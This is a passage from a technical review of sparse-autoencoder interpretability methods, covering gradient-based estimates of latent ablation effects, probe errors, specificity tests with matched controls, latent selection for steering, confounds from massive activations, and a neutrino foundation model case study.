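A researcher who has the model itself doesn't need to guess the function. After the model processes a prompt, backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, can calculate the gradient g. This lists how fast the output would change with each entry of the activity vector. The estimated effect of ablating a latent with activation z and decoder direction d is:

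estimated effect = −z × (d · g)

For example, if z is 5, d is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (0.2, −0.1), then d · g is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 and the estimated effect is −5 × 0.04 = −0.2. If the latent is active on several tokens, the researcher adds up the estimates. Each prompt needs only one backward pass, because the same g can be used for every latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the same idea to find latents that contribute to misaligned answers.

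On the Turkish prompt, the estimated changes were 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability across the task. The actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The method assumes that the output changes linearly with the activity, so it becomes less reliable for larger edits.

### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

To turn an association into a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe. It predicts the output from how far the last token's activity extends along a latent's decoder direction. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average edit gives a predicted effect. They then proved that the gap between this prediction and the gradient estimate splits exactly into three terms:

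probe prediction − gradient estimate = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

Each of their three small examples isolates one term. The last column adds the average change that the edit would really cause:

| Source of the gap | Observed activity | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
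| Omitted variable | Two entries that are always equal | The second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. The probe's straight line between the points at −1 and 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term arises when the latent's activity correlates with something the edit doesn't change. In the second example, the probe attributes the second entry's effect to the first. In a language model, the omitted variable can be another latent or the activity on another token.

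The covariance term matters for ablation because ablation changes the activity most where the latent is most active, and the model may also be more sensitive there. In the third example, the edit and the slope of the curve are both 0 at one point, while at the other the edit is −2 and the slope is 1. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives −0.5, but averaging the two products gives −1.

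The third example also shows that the gradient estimate is not always the better prediction. The actual change is −0.5, as the probe predicted, and the gradient estimate is twice that. The theorem explains how a probe differs from the gradient estimate, which is only approximate for large edits.

### Predictions against real ablations

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction by ablating single latents in four models. The table gives how often each prediction had the right sign and how well it correlated with the actual change:

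| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Gradients clearly did better. The probe scored only 17 to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing the sign at random, because it reads only the last token. If a latent is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. They also tried two fairer probes that read every token. The sign of these probes' predictions matched that of the gradient estimate only about half the time in the Gemma models, 60 to 66% of the time in GPT-2 and 84% in Llama. Reading only the last token therefore doesn't explain why the probes were unreliable in most of the models.

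The probes also greatly overestimated the effects of steering. For the latents that FDFI selected, the gradient estimate of the effect was typically only 3 to 5% of what the probe implied.

The gradient's advantage depended on the strength of the intervention. Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked latent had the strongest steering effect in 28 combinations of model and task. For small steps, the gradient's top-ranked latent was correct in all 28, which is close to guaranteed because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. When they steered with each latent's maximum observed activation, it was correct in 16, compared with 3 for FDFI and about 3 for a random choice. At five times the maximum, it was correct in only 5.

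In a further test, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated them together on prompts that hadn't been used to choose them. The sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe weight in all 28 combinations. They had a larger effect than FDFI's sets in 23, but the overall difference from FDFI was not significant. A large effect is to be expected, because the gradient method selects the latents with the largest total estimated effect. The effect may not be specific to the task, since ablating the same latents could also change the answers to unrelated questions.

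### Enriched latents and matched controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests for this kind of specificity. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each latent's concept was the next word or word piece whose frequency rose most, relative to its overall frequency, when the latent was active.

To pass the test, a latent needed an enrichment above 4. The test rejected all 16 fakes, which were random directions, scrambled latents, noisy copies of latents and nearly dead latents. An enrichment score can therefore distinguish real latents from fake ones, but this doesn't establish that the model uses a latent to predict the concept.

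To find out, the researchers took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each latent's contribution from the model's activity. They then calculated:

specificity = (rise in loss on the concept − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error

Suppose a latent's concept is "York". Ablating the latent raises the loss by 0.30 where "York" is the next token and by 0.02 elsewhere, and the standard error of the difference is 0.10. The specificity is then 0.28 / 0.10 = 2.8. A latent passed if ablating it raised the loss on its concept and the specificity was above 1.96.

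Each latent had three controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but associated with other concepts. Without controls, a latent could seem important for its concept just because removing it disturbs the model a lot. The researchers tested the controls on the original latent's concept. They dropped latents whose concept was too rare in the test data and a few without a suitable control, leaving 405. Ablation supported the link to the concept for 45% of these latents and 0.5% of the controls.

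Strong enrichment is informative, since ablation supported hardly any of the controls. But it is far from sufficient, because ablation failed to support many of the enriched latents, even though they were the most enriched in each SAE. The share that ablation supported varied by layer, from 24% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M to 58% at layer 16 of Pythia-410M.

Some of the other 55% may have real effects that the test missed. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers used gradients to find directions that should affect the concept, then ablated them. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, ablating such directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test has no working positive control there. In Pythia-160M alone, the test detected effects for 40% of enriched latents and none of the controls. The 90% figure may overstate the test's sensitivity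 to latents, because the researchers chose the directions for their influence on the output, and a latent's real effect could be weaker and harder to detect.

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, activating latents where they were normally inactive. This supported 65% of the enriched latents, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Redundancy may explain the higher figure. If two latents each carry enough information to predict "York", removing either one changes little because the other is a backup. Activating one in a text where both are inactive can still make "York" more likely. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no influence. Removing groups of related latents is a better test, though it doesn't rule out a backup elsewhere in the network.

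### Choosing latents for steering

Steering a model requires latents that change its output in a useful way. People usually look for a latent with a clear description, assuming that an interpretable latent also steers well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity.

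For interpretability, they used a standard test of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. For steering, a judge model gave the resulting text 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them gives zero, so text that expresses the concept but is gibberish scores zero.

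The rank correlation between an SAE's average interpretability and its average steering score was 0.30 (Kendall's tau). In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse. Wang and colleagues compared averages over whole SAEs, so the result doesn't show how well one latent's description predicts that latent's steering effect.

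In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select latents by their effect on the model's output. Wang and colleagues tested this selection method and a new one of their own. Theirs amplifies a latent and measures how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changes. The average steering scores, out of 2, were:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
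|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by the output score of Arad and colleagues | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents by their effect on the output gave a large relative improvement, but even the best average is only a fifth of the maximum. The new measure's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues divided the latents into tiers by the size of the change, tried steering with each tier and kept the one that worked best for each SAE.

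They also report that the correlation with interpretability vanishes once they select effective latents, but the figure they give, −0.07, is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this correlation could be near zero even if the more interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection. Correlating interpretability with the scores after selection would test the claim directly.

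### Very large activations

A large ablation effect can also come from the way an SAE divides up the activity. Language models often produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activity vector, mostly on a few tokens such as the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that, because of these values, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activity lay along a single direction.

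A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose the massive activation has the activity vector (120, 0). One latent with the decoder direction (1, 0) and an activation of 120 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and activations of 100 each, because their second entries cancel. But ablating the first of these two latents changes the reconstruction to (60, −80). The second entry should be zero, so the model now receives a large, meaningless signal.

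The latents with the largest ablation effects often came from such arrangements. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating them raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained with another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four models, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. As expected from the example, this caused 88 to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole contribution.

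The problem depends on the model and the SAE design. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred in other runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty also largely avoided the problem in all eight models tested. In the example, the single latent has a total activation of 120 and the pair has a total of 200, so the penalty is lower for the single latent.

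Researchers can correct an existing SAE by excluding latents that partly align with the dominant direction from the ranking. This removed at most 4% of the latents and raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to 78–96%. More thoroughly, they can remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the share that recurred in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

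The correction also improved results on a behavioural test. Delisle and Tan tried to use five of the top 50 latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from zero to 32% after they excluded the misleading latents. It rose from zero to only 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so reproducible latents are not necessarily effective.

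Ablating only on ordinary tokens helps in some models. Guo and colleagues never changed the first token. Leaving that token out reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Another precaution is to replace an activation with a more typical value than zero, which may itself be unusual for a latent that is nearly always active. Delisle and Tan tried replacing each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same latent. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 latents then recurred, but only 28% did in Pythia-1.4B, so using a more typical value doesn't reliably solve the problem.

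### Thirteen candidates in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, combined association, controls for confounds and ablation in one procedure and set the thresholds in advance. They studied PolarBERT, a transformer that processes data from IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino interacts in or near the ice, sensors record pulses of light. PolarBERT condenses the pulses from each event into 256 numbers, and a final stage, the direction head, uses them to predict where the neutrino came from. The SAE turns the 256 numbers into 1,024 latents, of which 16 are active on average.

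The data come from a simulation, so the true directions are known. IceCube also marks some pulses as auxiliary, which means that no neighbouring sensor detected light at about the same time. These pulses are more likely to be noise. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish clean events, with few auxiliary pulses, from events in which such pulses dominate. A candidate had to pass three stages:

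- **Association.** The latent must separate the two kinds of event with an AUROC of at least 0.75.
- **Selectivity.** It must still separate them when the researchers compare events with similar brightness, numbers of pulses and directions, and again on events that they had not used to find it. Clean events tend to be brighter, so a latent for brightness could otherwise pass as one for cleanliness.
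- **Causal effect.** Removing the latent must change a prediction by more than a fixed minimum and by clearly more than removing any of 20 control latents with similar firing rates typically does. The controls exclude very active latents, whose removal damages the whole reconstruction.

The researchers list 13 leading candidates. Their results give these numbers for each stage:

| Stage | Latents for clean events | Latents for auxiliary-dominated events |
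|---|---|---|
| Leading candidates | 7 | 6 |
| AUROC of at least 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted after the selectivity tests | 2 | 1 |
| Causal effect on the predicted direction | 0 | 0 |

The number of latents for clean events rises from one to two because the researchers kept latent 1006 as a secondary finding. Its AUROC was only 0.70, but it remained predictive after they matched the events. The main latent for clean events, latent 640, had an AUROC of 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after the strictest matching. It responds to events that are both clean and bright. Latent 195, for auxiliary-dominated events, kept an AUROC of about 0.85 after matching. However, the researchers could not match on the number of ordinary pulses, because it almost completely determines an event's class.

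None of the three accepted latents affected the predicted direction. Removing latent 640 increased the average error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the control latents. Replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the predicted direction by 56°. To test for backup latents, the researchers removed all 194 latents that became less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rose, but the error changed by only 0.02°. Giving events from one class the latent values of the other also made no difference.

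One rejected candidate, latent 973, did have a large effect: removing it increased the error by 15° on bright clean events and 11° on dim ones. It is active on about 40% of events and is more active, on average, in brighter ones, but its activation barely distinguishes a bright event from a dim one. Both raising and lowering the activation made the predictions worse, whereas they should have shifted consistently if the direction head used the latent as a measure of brightness. The latent seems to keep the 256 numbers within the range that the direction head can use. A researcher who looked only at ablation effects might have mistaken it for the model's brightness latent.

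The SAE could have split the activity in a way that hid the latents important for direction. To check this, the researchers trained other SAEs to preserve the direction head's output. Two of these SAEs had 16 and 11 latents that affected the direction, but none of those latents passed the tests for any named property, such as brightness, depth or event shape. The direction head therefore seems to depend on something not on the researchers' list of properties.

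They then trained a second output stage, the uncertainty head, to predict the size of PolarBERT's error from the same 256 numbers. With this head, latent 640 gave the opposite result. Removing it multiplied the predicted error plus one degree by about 1.36, so a predicted error of 10° would become 14°. The matching latents in three SAEs trained with other seeds also had a clear effect. For latent 195, the effect exceeded the minimum only in the original SAE. Two of the other three SAEs had a similar latent, but the effect of removing it was below the minimum.

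Whether a latent is causal therefore depends on which output the researcher measures. The uncertainty head also provides only limited evidence about PolarBERT, because it was not part of the original model. The researchers fitted it to predict errors, and clean, bright events have smaller errors, so a latent that tracks those events would help it do so. As with the cell-type classifier in the mouse study, the ablation shows what a newly fitted predictor relies on. For this reason, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues treat the result as a positive control, which shows that their procedure can detect a causal latent where they expect one.
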